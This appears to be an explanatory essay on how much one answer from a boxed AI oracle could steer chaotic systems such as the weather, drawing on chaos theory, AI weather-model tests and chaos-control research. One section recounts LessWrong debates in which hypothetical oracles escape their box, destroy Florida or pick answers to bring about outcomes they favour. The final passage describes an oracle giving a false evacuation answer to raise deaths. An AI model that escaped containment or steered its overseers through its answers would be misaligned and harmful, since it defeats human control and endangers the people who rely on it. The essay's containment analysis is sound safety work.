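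Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested how complete such measurements have to be. They simulated networks of 1,000 copies of a small language model, each deciding whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. They also asked the model 200 times about each combination of contacts and sharers possible in those networks. The resulting probabilities predicted fairly accurately what fraction of agents had to start with the post for it to reach at least half the network. On one network, this fraction ranged from about 6% to 21%, depending on the post.

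The predictions were poor when they ignored how many contacts an agent had. When 2 of its 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent almost never shared it. When 20 of 100 had done so, it shared with a probability between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini also made predictions from an average response that depended only on the fraction of contacts who had shared. For a network with a few very well-connected agents, they predicted from this average that almost any initial fraction of sharers would set off a large cascade. Using the full measurements, they predicted a threshold between 4% and 13%.

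Errors also matter most near the threshold. Suppose each additional sharer leads on average to *g* more, each of whom leads to another *g*. One extra sharer then adds 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, or 1/(1 − *g*), sharers in total. That is 2 when *g* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. A small mistake in measuring how agents respond grows by the same factor, so a sender can be fairly sure when a system is far from tipping, but it is much harder to tell whether the system is just short of the threshold or just past it.

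Chance adds to the uncertainty in small groups. In Centola and colleagues' model, a minority of 20% to 30% succeeds only sometimes in a group of 24 over a short period. In very large populations, the threshold settles at 24.3%. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that the behaviour of AI populations matches exact predictions only above a certain size.

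An oracle that answers only when asked cannot choose to answer when a system is near its threshold. But its operators may tend to ask at those times. When a bank is already in trouble, for example, regulators are much more likely to ask whether it will survive the week.

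## How chaotic systems amplify a small difference

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, yet a tiny difference between two starting states grows exponentially until it is as large as the system allows. This happens from almost any starting state, whereas a small push to a system with a tipping point fades unless the system is already near that point. The atmosphere is the best-known example of chaos, so one answer on a screen could plausibly change the weather weeks later.

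### Maxwell and Poincaré

In his *Essay on Determinism and Free Will* (1873), Maxwell called a system unstable if an infinitely small change now may make a finite difference within a finite time. In a stable system, such a change makes only an infinitely small difference later. Approximate knowledge of an unstable system is not enough to predict its future.

His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest, a spore that blights all the potatoes, and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". He called such states singular points and thought that all great human achievements depend on taking advantage of them. But he also believed they are isolated and make up a negligible part of life, so people's conduct is often predictable.

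In *Chance*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1908) gave examples of small causes with large effects. A cone standing on its point will fall, but a breath of air determines which way. A temperature difference of a tenth of a degree at one spot determines which districts a cyclone destroys.

He then showed that instability can build up without a rare moment of balance. If a gas molecule's path changes slightly before a collision, it changes much more afterwards. If each collision multiplies the deviation by *A*, then *n* collisions multiply it by *A*ⁿ. With *A* = 10, a deviation grows a billionfold in nine collisions, and a molecule collides a great many times every second.

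Differences can also accumulate much more slowly. Poincaré considered minor planets whose daily motions around the sun differ by a thousandth of an arcsecond. The gap between them reaches one arcsecond in three years and a full circle in three or four million years. It grows by the same amount each day, whereas the molecule's deviation is multiplied by the same factor at each collision.

### Lorenz's three equations

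Even a system of three equations can be chaotic. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied one such system, a simplified description of a layer of fluid heated from below. Warm fluid rises, cold fluid sinks, and the circulation reverses at irregular intervals without settling into a repeating pattern.

Lorenz argued that a system that stays within bounds and never repeats itself must be unstable. Because it stays within bounds, it must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If it were stable, it would then follow nearly the same course as last time and go on repeating itself.

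The atmosphere does not appear to repeat itself, so Lorenz concluded that nobody can predict its distant future without knowing its present state exactly. His argument did not establish how distant that future is, and he wrote that it could be "a few days or a few centuries". Lorenz (1982) later explained that most estimates come from running a computer model from two or more similar starting states and measuring how the results diverge.

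### The doubling map

Suppose a difference starts at size *d* and grows at a rate λ. After a time *t* its size is

*d* · e^(λ*t*),

so it reaches a visible size *D* after a time ln(*D*/*d*)/λ.

The doubling map is one of the simplest systems that behaves this way. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and keep only the fractional part, so that 0.8 becomes 1.6 and then 0.6. A number that starts at 0.2 returns to 0.2 every four steps. A number that starts at 0.2001 stays close to it at first:

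| Steps | First number | Second number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2016 | 0.0016 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.2256 | 0.0256 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.6096 | 0.4096 |

In binary, doubling a number moves every digit one place to the left, and keeping only the fractional part discards the digit that crosses the point. If two numbers between 0 and 1 differ only in their 30th binary digit, they differ by less than a billionth. After 29 steps that digit is in first place, so one number is in the lower half of the range and the other is in the upper half.

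If the numbers differ in the 40th digit instead, the initial difference is about a thousand times smaller, but it takes only ten more steps to reach the first digit. Making the initial difference another thousand times smaller adds another ten steps. In a system like this, a smaller disturbance takes longer to have its effect, but the eventual effect is just as large.

The same arithmetic limits prediction. Shukla's lecture notes, *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026), point out that a computer that stores the starting number to 53 binary digits has used up all of them after 53 steps. Shukla also distinguishes chaos from simple instability. In a chaotic system, something keeps folding the states back into a limited range. If the map kept the whole part of each number, differences would still double, but the numbers would grow without limit.

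### Lorenz's finite limit

In *Predictability*, a talk with a subtitle about whether a butterfly in Brazil could cause a tornado in Texas, Lorenz (1972) estimated that small errors in large weather patterns double in about three days. If every difference in the atmosphere grew at that rate, making one a thousand times smaller would delay its effects by about a month, and making it a trillion times smaller would delay them by four months.

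In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) had already made the stronger claim that in some flows the delay has an upper limit. Small weather features change faster than large ones. An error in a cloud's position can double in an hour or less, and once it is large enough it creates errors in bigger features.

Suppose an error takes seven days to spread from medium-sized features to the largest ones, and each step between smaller sizes takes half as long as the step above it. The total time is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … days, which stays below 14 however many steps there are. An error that starts ten steps down takes 13.99 days, and one that starts at any smaller size takes less than 20 minutes longer.

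Lorenz described such flows as "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems", although they follow fixed rules. They are unstable in Maxwell's literal sense, because even an infinitely small difference would matter within about two weeks. If differences grew exponentially at a fixed rate, an infinitely small one would take infinitely long to matter.

Meteorologists widely accept the theory, but the model behind it is more controversial. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that the model uses an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasizes results for flow with relatively energetic small eddies. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) describes how interactions between many eddies in two-dimensional flow can instead make the large-scale motion more predictable. *One Saddle Point and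 Two Types of Sensitivities* compares Lorenz's 1963 and 1969 models and cautions against treating either as proof of a universal two-week limit.

Better evidence for a limit comes from simulations that include much more physics. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), used ICON, a weather model that solves the equations of atmospheric physics. They reduced the uncertainty in its starting conditions in steps, from the level of current forecasts to a thousandth of that. The first reductions steadily extended the useful range of the forecasts, but later ones helped less and less, and the range levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. The number depends on how much error a user will tolerate, and all the runs started from a single day's weather.

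Today's forecasts may be limited by large-scale errors in their starting conditions rather than by errors that spread up from the smallest scales. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggested that this may often be the case, after examining simulations of two winter storms in which the starting errors were greatest at the largest scales. Selz and Craig agree about current forecasts, and estimate that small-scale errors would take over once the starting uncertainty fell to about a tenth of today's level.

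This disagreement matters less for the effects of a message. A forecast begins with errors of every size, but the futures after a "yes" and after a "no" begin with the same storms and winds. Their only initial difference is tiny, so it has to grow from the small scales.

### From an answer to a storm

Suppose a woman reads "yes" on a screen and gets up to make a phone call, but would have stayed in her chair after a "no". Her movement stirs the air in the room, and some of that air leaves through a window. If the disturbance reaches a rain cloud, it can grow in the three stages that Selz and Craig describe.

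The difference first grows extremely fast where moist air rises and its water vapour condenses, releasing heat. Within 6 to 12 hours, the clouds in the two futures no longer resemble each other. Waves in the air and outflow from the cloud tops then spread the difference more widely, altering the winds around regions of high and low pressure. The difference grows along with these weather systems, and after about two weeks even the planet-sized patterns differ.

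The least certain part is how the disturbance travels from the room to the cloud. The most detailed ICON simulation had grid points 2.5 kilometres apart, much too far apart to represent a person, and its starting differences covered the whole globe. In the 1972 talk, Lorenz mentioned an unconfirmed hypothesis that a butterfly's influence spreads in turbulent air but not in calm air. He also thought that a disturbance might be unable to cross the equator, and he left the question in his title unanswered. An experiment on the real atmosphere cannot settle that question, because no one can observe what would have happened without the disturbance.

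Small differences can grow in everyday life as well as in weather. Poincaré imagines a man walking to work who dies when a roofer drops a tile on him. If the man had passed a moment later, he would have lived. An answer that took him a second longer to read could have delayed him enough to save him.

Lorenz argued that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can help cause a tornado, so can all its other flaps, those of millions of other butterflies, and everything people do. A flap can prevent a tornado as easily as cause one. He proposed that, over the years, tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order of weather events.

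Suppose 1,000 towns each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hit by a tornado in a certain week two months from now. Whether the oracle answers "yes" or "no", a tornado hits one of them on average. But by then the weather after a "yes" is unrelated to the weather after a "no", so the two answers almost always lead to different towns being hit. The actual difference between the outcomes can therefore be as large as the destruction of a town. The expected difference is zero because, as far as anyone can tell when the oracle sends its answer, each town's chance is one in a thousand either way.

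Poincaré explained why the odds are even in such cases. On a roulette dial with 100 alternating red and black sections, changing the strength of the spin by about a thousandth is enough to move the needle from red to black, and nobody can control a spin that finely. Any player's usual range of strengths includes many narrow bands that lead to red and nearly as many that lead to black.

Large realised differences are therefore common. The woman's cough, or the heat from a computer that displays no answer, may change the weather as much as the oracle's answer does. A large realised difference does not show that a sender has any influence over the result or could ever deliberately steer it.

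### Tests of AI weather models

Many forecasters now use AI models trained on records of past weather. These models are fast and often as accurate as models based on physics. Selz and Craig tested whether tiny differences grow realistically in six of them: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that calculates large-scale air movements from physics and uses AI for processes such as cloud formation.

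Selz and Craig ran each model five times from the weather of 26 June 2021, when strong storms were over North America. The starting conditions differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. They measured how far the winds in the five runs diverged, expressed as kinetic energy. In the most detailed ICON simulation, this energy grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The growth then slowed, and after about two days the energy was doubling roughly once a day.

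None of the AI models reproduced this behaviour in a physically consistent way, and some behaved differently on a graphics processor (GPU) than on an ordinary processor (CPU):

| Model and processor | Fast early growth | Limit of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | yes, in areas of rain | about 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | no | no sign of one |
| FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU | no | no sign of one |
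| FourCastNet and GenCast on a GPU | weak, from numerical noise | weak signs |
| NeuralGCM on a GPU | yes, from numerical noise | about 17 days |
| GraphCast | yes, from numerical noise | about 15 days on a GPU, 17 on a CPU |

The numerical noise, meaning errors in the computer's arithmetic, was larger than the differences under test. It was scattered evenly over the map instead of appearing where it rained. Running FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU removed it completely.

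Selz and Craig think the training data are the likely cause. AI models learn from estimates of past weather whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the differences in the test, so they cannot learn the effects of such small differences. The researchers saw no sign that this harms everyday forecasts, where the starting errors are large and grow realistically in the AI models. But they consider conventional models more reliable for studying the limits of prediction.

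In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer the more specific explanation that the training data leave out small, fast motions. They tested it on equations, also devised by Lorenz, that link eight slow variables to 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on different parts of the simulated data. A network trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. In a network trained on all the data, small differences grew rapidly, much as they do in the equations themselves, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

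The pattern was similar in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Tiny differences grew slowly in the 24-hour version and much faster in the 1-hour version, but the 1-hour version's forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the faster growth is the true butterfly effect, partly because it did not always begin where it rained. They conclude that leaving out small motions helps a model predict large weather patterns but makes it represent the atmosphere less faithfully.

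Some newer weather models use random numbers to produce a range of possible forecasts. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them, NeuralGCM-ENS, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and GenCast, with a conventional system. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over time, as they should. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales. The clearest evidence comes from NeuralGCM-ENS, whose small-scale differences started out too weak and remained so. In the other three, the small-scale differences were already near their maximum at the start, so they had little room to grow.

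A forecaster who relies on such a model may not see the amplification at all. Suppose she runs the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather twice, with and without a disturbance a thousandth the size of today's starting errors. The disturbance has a millionth of their energy, so if its energy doubles once a day, it will take about 20 days to grow as large as those errors are at the start. She could reasonably conclude that small events do not affect next month's weather, but in ICON a disturbance of that size ruins the forecast in less than two weeks. If she uses GraphCast on a GPU instead, the two forecasts will soon separate, but arithmetic errors may be the cause, and the forecasts might separate even if both runs started from identical data.

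## When a sender can steer a chaotic system

An oracle's answer may determine which of 1,000 towns a tornado hits two months later, but the oracle can't exploit this unless it knows which answer leads to which town. In 2012, people argued about whether a very intelligent system could ever know this.

### The sneeze and the hurricane

Stuart Armstrong, who later helped design the low-bandwidth oracle, posted a proposal on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. He wanted to penalize an AI for making the world different from how it would have been without the AI, which would give it a reason to keep its impact small. The comparison would use a coarse description of the world that left out trivial differences, such as the positions of individual air molecules.

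In the comments, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that trivial differences grow. Even the electrical activity in a sealed computer eventually affects the world outside, so an AI would need enormous power to keep the world on its original course. He imagined someone asking an oracle whether a certain Turing machine, an idealized computer, ever halts. The oracle answers "YES", and seeing the word makes the reader sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realizes this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

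A sneeze could plausibly have such an effect, because small differences grow fast in the atmosphere. Paul Christiano doubted that the oracle could know about it. He pointed out that Armstrong's penalty depends on the AI's own beliefs, so the sneeze matters only as far as it changes the AI's estimate of the probability of a hurricane. He suggested modelling the hurricane as depending on whether an even or an odd number of a million events occur. Any one of these events, including the sneeze, can determine whether there is a hurricane. But if just one of the others is a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is 50% with or without the sneeze.

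A commenter, Wedrifid, replied that such a "background probability" exists only in the mind of someone who doesn't know what will happen. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a hurricane occurs only in the world without the sneeze.

Wedrifid and Christiano were both right, but Wedrifid was describing the realised difference, which is as large as the destruction of Florida, and Christiano was describing the expected difference, which may be close to zero. The expected difference is what matters for steering, because an oracle can choose its answer only on the basis of what it knows. Yudkowsky had assumed an oracle that knows enough, so Christiano's argument works only if no oracle could. Christiano's own model can show how much an oracle would need to know.

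### Even or odd

Suppose a hurricane forms if an odd number of events occur. The sender controls one event and has a forecast for each of *n* others. Each forecast is right with probability *c*, and the errors are independent. The sender predicts correctly whether the other events will add up to an odd or an even number if it makes an even number of mistakes, because two mistakes cancel. With two events, this has a probability of *c*² + (1 − *c*)², which equals ½ + ½(2*c* − 1)². With *n* events it is

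½ + ½(2*c* − 1)ⁿ.

If the sender is 90% sure about each of 20 events, (2*c* − 1)ⁿ is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, so the sender can choose between a 49.4% and a 50.6% chance of a hurricane. The expected difference is about 1.2% of the stakes, and the steering gain is half of that. With 100 such events, the expected difference falls to about two ten-billionths of the stakes.

The figures below show how far the sender's one bit can move the probability of a hurricane, from its lowest value to its highest.

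| Other events | 90% sure of each | 99% sure of each | 99.9% sure of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 67% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.00000002% | 13% | 82% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.0000002% | 14% |

Christiano had written that one event is informative only to someone with nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. Wedrifid pointed out that any information is enough, provided that it covers every event. Christiano answered that the effect falls exponentially with the number of events that the sender does not know almost perfectly, and that two to the power of minus a billion can fairly be called "not much". The table supports his answer, but it also shows that a sender who is 99.9% sure of each event keeps some control over a system with 1,000 of them. His conclusion therefore holds only if the weather depends on a vast number of events that nobody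 can predict. He named quantum events, which physicists usually treat as random, and any real chaotic system contains astronomical numbers of them.

The model fits a hurricane that is months away, but not one that is a day from the coast. By then, the hurricane's path depends mainly on a few large-scale winds that forecasters can measure, and a sneeze will not turn it around.

In the doubling map, the sender's influence also depends on how large the push is compared with their uncertainty. Suppose the sender knows only that the starting number lies in a range of width *w*, with every value equally likely, and can add a small amount *d* to it. The range after the push overlaps the range before it, except for a share *d*/*w* at each end. The push therefore can't change the probability of any later event by more than *d*/*w*, however many steps pass, because each step doubles both the effect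 of the push and the sender's uncertainty. A sender who knows the number to within a thousandth and can push it by a millionth can change a probability by at most 0.1 percentage points. A sneeze moves the air in one room, so a sender would have to know the rest of the atmosphere in comparable detail to steer the weather with it.

### From a theorem to a technology

Wedrifid then offered a scenario that does not require predicting how the air will move. Someone again asks an oracle whether a Turing machine halts. The machine is designed so that establishing that it halts proves a theorem. The researchers do not yet realize that the theorem will lead to a new understanding of a detail in applied physics, and then to a new way of producing energy. The oracle knows enough about people and economies to predict roughly what would follow. It also reasons that refusing to answer might be worse, because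 a refusal would show the researchers how important the answer is.

Yudkowsky congratulated Wedrifid and argued that one predictable effect of this kind is enough to show that an answer's side effects won't always cancel out. He would have chosen an example in which an answer predictably leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the oracle does everything it can to reunite them.

This is a much better argument than the one about the sneeze. A theorem's usefulness doesn't depend on the weather, and if one engineer misses its importance, another may notice it. If the chain has four links and each has an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain has a 0.8⁴, or 41%, chance of holding. The hurricane calculation also multiplied factors of 0.8, but it had 20 or 100 of them. People pursuing a goal correct many small disturbances of the kind that would change the weather, so a forecaster has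 far fewer uncertain steps to get right.

The scenario still exaggerates the effect of a "yes". The researchers get no proof they can check, so they have to trust the oracle that the theorem is true. They might also have proved it themselves a year later. In that case, the expected difference is the value of having the technology a year earlier, which is much less than the value of the technology itself.

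Christiano did not deny that an answer could have large effects of this kind. In the version he defended, the penalty covers only what happens outside the box during the next hour. After thirty minutes, the operators destroy everything in the box except a small register holding the answer, which they read only when the hour is over. The penalty discourages the oracle from breaking out before then, but it doesn't cover what people do after reading the answer. Christiano was very sceptical that anyone could stop an oracle from choosing its answer maliciously. Yudkowsky asked whether this design's safety came from the impact penalty at all, or simply from an AI that cares about one hour, sends a limited number of bits and then ceases to exist.

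Christiano's argument therefore covers effects that pass through chaotic systems such as the weather, but Wedrifid's example shows that it doesn't cover effects that pass through the reader's decisions.

### Choosing the better of two futures

Suppose a sender could somehow foresee the full consequences of both answers. Let V₀ and V₁ be the values of the two futures. In a chaotic system, after enough time, they are like two independent draws from the same range of possible outcomes. Assume that this range is a bell curve with an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The better of the two futures equals their average plus half the gap between them:

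max(V₀, V₁) = (V₀ + V₁)/2 + |V₁ − V₀|/2.

The first part averages μ, which is what a coin flip would give. The gap V₁ − V₀ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √2·σ, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. The steering gain is half of this:

σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ.

A real sender can only forecast the values of the two futures. If the forecasts have a correlation of *r* with the true values, the average difference between the futures' expected values is multiplied by *r*, so the steering gain falls to 0.56*r*σ.

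Here the natural spread σ replaces the stakes. Suppose a country's annual storm damage has a standard deviation of $10 billion. One bit is worth $5.6 billion to a sender with perfect foresight and $560 million to one whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.1 with the actual damage. If the correlation is one in ten billion, the bit is worth 56 cents.

The figure of 0.56 assumes a bell curve, which describes rare disasters badly. Suppose a hurricane has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying a certain city in each of the two futures. A hostile sender with perfect foresight can choose a future in which the city is destroyed only if there is one, so it raises the chance of destruction only to about two in a thousand. A helpful sender with the same foresight can save the city unless the hurricane destroys it in both futures, which lowers the chance to one in a million.

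Timing also limits how well the sender can steer. An hour after the answer, the weather is nearly identical in the two futures, so the sender's choice makes almost no difference. Let ρ be the correlation between the weather in the two futures, and let *r* now be the correlation between the predicted difference and the actual difference. The steering gain is then 0.56*r*σ√(1 − ρ). As time passes, ρ falls from nearly one to zero, which increases the gain, but *r* also falls, which reduces it. By the time a disturbance as small as a sneeze has completely changed the weather, realistic forecasts of that change are no longer useful.

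A sender who can choose repeatedly is in a much stronger position than one who chooses once. Suppose the outcome is the sum of 72 independent hourly contributions of equal size, and each hour the sender picks whichever of two possibilities it forecasts to be better. The total gain is 72 times the gain from one hour, but the standard deviation of the total is only √72, or about 8.5, times that of one hour. With perfect hourly forecasts, the sender gains about 4.8 standard deviations of the total. If the forecasts have only a 0.1 correlation with the results, it still gains 0.48, nearly as much as from a single choice with perfect foresight. The sender can also observe the system again before each choice.

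### Controlling chaos

Physicists have used repeated small adjustments to control chaotic systems since around 1990. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes a method that relies on the infinitely many repeating paths a chaotic system typically contains. These paths are all unstable, so a system that follows one soon drifts off it. The operator picks a path that gives good performance and waits until the system passes close to it. The operator then measures the system after each circuit and slightly changes one setting, so that the next circuit brings the system back towards the path.

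Suppose a deviation from the chosen path doubles at each step, and the largest correction available is 0.01. The operator can cancel the next deviation only if the present one is below 0.005. If the system wanders evenly between 0 and 1, it is within 0.005 of the path about 1% of the time, so the operator waits about 100 steps on average. With corrections a tenth as large, the wait is about 1,000 steps. Ott and his co-authors derived a similar relation between correction size and waiting time for more complicated systems and confirmed it in a simulation. They also found that random noise can occasionally knock the system off its path, after which the operator has to wait again.

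The operator doesn't need to know the system's equations, because a long record of measurements is enough to find the repeating paths and the right corrections. Ott and colleagues considered chaos an advantage because it offers many different paths to choose from, whereas small adjustments to a non-chaotic system produce only small changes.

Later work shortened the wait by also steering the system towards its target. *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) gives an example in which a system would normally take about ten billion units of time to come near a chosen state, but small directed pushes brought it there in about ten units. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) showed that a simple version of this method still works despite noise in systems that a single variable can approximately describe.

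### A spacecraft that changed its destination

NASA had already used this kind of sensitivity in space. In November 1978, its ISEE-3 spacecraft entered an orbit around a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth in the direction of the Sun, where it measured the stream of particles from the Sun. Such an orbit is unstable, so small errors grow and the spacecraft drifts away unless its operators correct them. According to eoPortal's *ISEE-3 / ICE*, an entry in a catalogue of satellite missions, they made 15 corrections in about four years, changing the spacecraft's speed by an average of only 2 metres per second each time.

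*The Third International Sun-Earth Explorer, the First Halo Orbiter* (Dunham, Folta and colleagues, 2021) describes how the mission designer Robert Farquhar realized that, because of the same instability, very small changes in speed could send the spacecraft to entirely different destinations. The spacecraft left its orbit in June 1982 and passed the Moon five times, the last time at a height of about 120 kilometres. In September 1985 it became the first spacecraft to fly past a comet, according to NASA's *ISEE-3/ICE*.

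Even here, the operators needed more than one engine firing. eoPortal counts 15 between the original orbit and the final departure from Earth's neighbourhood, only four of them planned, while Nave's *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* gives 37 over eighteen months. Each firing had its own direction, strength and timing, so the instructions came to far more than 37 bits. It also helped that the operators could calculate the motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun years ahead, which nobody can do for the weather.

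### Forecasts and random nudges

For weather control, the most direct test of how much it helps to know where to push used the three equations that Lorenz published in 1963. When plotted, their solutions trace a shape like a butterfly's two wings. A solution circles one wing for a while, then switches to the other, at irregular intervals. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried to keep the system on one wing.

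One run of the equations stood in for nature. The controller received only inaccurate measurements of that run's state, once every eight steps. After each measurement, the controller made three forecasts from slightly different starting points. If at least one forecast showed a switch to the other wing, the controller nudged the simulated nature at each of the next seven steps, then measured again.

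The controller compared a forecast that switched wings with one that did not, and pushed nature from the first towards the second. These pushes could be as small as about 0.04, which is 3% of the typical measurement error and an eighth of the error in the controller's estimate of the system's state. With pushes of 0.05, the controller kept nature on one wing for 8,000 steps. Pushes in random directions were ineffective.

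Forecast length also mattered. The controller rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits of a wing, and did best with forecasts of about four. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (Sawada, 2024) describes a different method that worked with shorter forecasts but needed larger pushes, because each push had less time to grow. Sawada's method succeeded throughout 16,000 rounds of measurement, while Miyoshi and Sun's sometimes failed even with its best settings.

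Many of the pushes appeared to have no effect. After some rounds, nature was still heading for the other wing, and only further rounds turned it back. But when Miyoshi and Sun repeated the experiment without the seemingly ineffective pushes, control became much less reliable. A single round could make a large difference only when the pushes were about as large as the distance the system moves by itself in one step.

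Three equations with fixed rules are much easier to control than an atmosphere. In *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2025) added changing seasons and random noise to another simple model of the atmosphere. Their controller estimates the chance of entering a dangerous state over the next several steps. If that chance passes a threshold, the controller calculates a push of limited size to reduce it. It repeats this process at each step because the noise makes old forecasts useless.

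### Weakening a simulated cyclone

People tried to control real storms before the theory existed. In 1961, an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and the winds near its centre seemed to weaken. The US government's Project Stormfury continued seeding hurricanes for about two decades but did not confirm a reliable effect.

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) tested a more selective approach on a simulated cyclone. As in the butterfly experiment, one simulation stood for nature, and the controller had to estimate that simulation's state from measurements. Every hour for 72 hours, the controller made 100 forecasts of the next hour. It used them to find where removing water vapour near the sea surface would raise the pressure at the cyclone's centre, which weakens the storm. It then removed vapour in those places.

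Five of the six settings that Sawada and colleagues tried weakened the cyclone. The most useful places to intervene were about 250 kilometres from the centre, where drier air weakened the tall clouds around the eye. An earlier study estimated that cooling the sea would work only if it covered about 100,000 square kilometres. Sawada and colleagues moved the intervention from hour to hour, which might keep each one below 1,000 square kilometres.

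That is still a very large intervention compared with a sneeze. It removed about half a gram of water vapour from each kilogram of air near the surface, roughly equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25% to 50%. The sixth setting limited the controller to the places where its estimates were clearest, which made the total intervention the smallest. It failed to weaken the cyclone, even with 72 chances.

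The test also made control easier than it would be in reality, because the forecasts used the same model as the simulated nature and the controller received dense, accurate measurements every hour. Sawada and colleagues did not claim to have shown that real cyclones are controllable.

### The real atmosphere

Takemasa Miyoshi has since developed a general theory of such methods. *Taming the Butterfly* (2026), an announcement by RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where he works, describes the theory as a duality between forecasting and control. Forecasters use measurements to adjust a model until it follows nature, while controllers use interventions to adjust nature until it follows a chosen run of the model, such as one in which a typhoon does no damage. In his conference abstract *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect* (2026), Miyoshi aims to extend control beyond the time over which the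 weather is predictable.

To keep a model close to nature, forecasters change its values all over the globe, which they can do because the model is in a computer. Sawada (2026) argues in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* that doing the same to the real atmosphere is impossible, and that a controller can at best hold a small region on a chosen course for a limited time. Differences from that course grow exponentially outside the controlled region and keep flowing into it.

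Sawada estimates how long control can last as

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln[(γ + λ)·*e*ᵢₙ / (*b*·*e*ₒᵤₜ)].

Here λ is the rate at which differences grow outside the region, and γ is the rate at which the controller reduces them inside. *b* is how strongly the surroundings affect the region, and *e*ᵢₙ and *e*ₒᵤₜ are the initial differences between the actual and desired states inside and outside it. Because of the logarithm, doubling the quantity in brackets extends control only by the time outside differences take to double. In simulations of a simpler chaotic system, Sawada controlled a square covering 1/256 of the total area. The system followed the chosen course there for a short time, then the surroundings pulled it away. The controller therefore has to keep choosing new targets.

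Japan's Moonshot programme, which funded several of these studies, aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050. Researchers have begun to use AI weather models to look for interventions, since testing many interventions on a physics-based model takes a lot of computing time. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) takes this approach by changing the starting conditions given to such models. But the AI models that Selz and Craig tested did not reproduce the growth of tiny differences in a physically consistent way. A small intervention that prevents a flood in an AI model might therefore have a different effect in the atmosphere.

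The best natural opportunity for a single nudge may be a storm near a point where its possible paths diverge. *Solving the puzzle of tropical cyclone track bifurcation* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculated where the surrounding winds would carry a storm from many slightly different positions. It identified lines, called fate boundaries, between starting positions that lead to very different destinations. Near Typhoon Khanun in August 2023, simulated storms that started 50 kilometres apart on opposite sides of one boundary were about 1,000 kilometres apart five days later. Those that started west of the boundary reached China, and those that started east of it turned towards Japan.

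These boundaries can be detected in advance. On 29 July, every forecast in the main European set predicted that Khanun would go to China, and the first forecasts of a turn towards Japan appeared on 30 July. Zou and colleagues found the possible turn in data from 27 July. They write that if anyone ever learns to move a storm, the boundaries would show where, when and in which direction to push it.

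Such opportunities are uncommon. Only 61 of 1,179 storms in the Northern Hemisphere between 2011 and 2025, about 5%, had forecasts that clearly split. The push needed would also be large by ordinary standards. The boundary was typically within 200 kilometres of the storm, and nobody can deliberately move a typhoon even one kilometre.

### What one answer could steer

Steering a chaotic system therefore takes good forecasts and usually many well-placed nudges, so one bit will rarely be enough. An oracle that answers a single question can't measure the result and correct it. It doesn't design the nudge either, because the physical disturbance is whatever the reader happens to do after seeing "yes" or "no". Even an oracle with perfect foresight could only choose between two disturbances, neither of which was designed to steer the system.

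One bit could be enough to steer a chaotic system if people had already built everything else needed. For example, a future fleet of ships that can shift a typhoon by 50 kilometres might wait beside a fate boundary, with orders to push the storm west after a "yes" and east after a "no". The oracle would need only a forecast like those of Zou and colleagues to decide which country the typhoon hits. Its answer would select one of two prepared plans, and its power would come from the ships.

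Without such a fleet, an oracle that wanted a hurricane to kill more people could still answer "no" when officials asked whether to evacuate the coast. It wouldn't need to influence the hurricane. It would need only an ordinary forecast, a day or two ahead, and officials who believed its answer.

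## What a limit on the number of bits does guarantee

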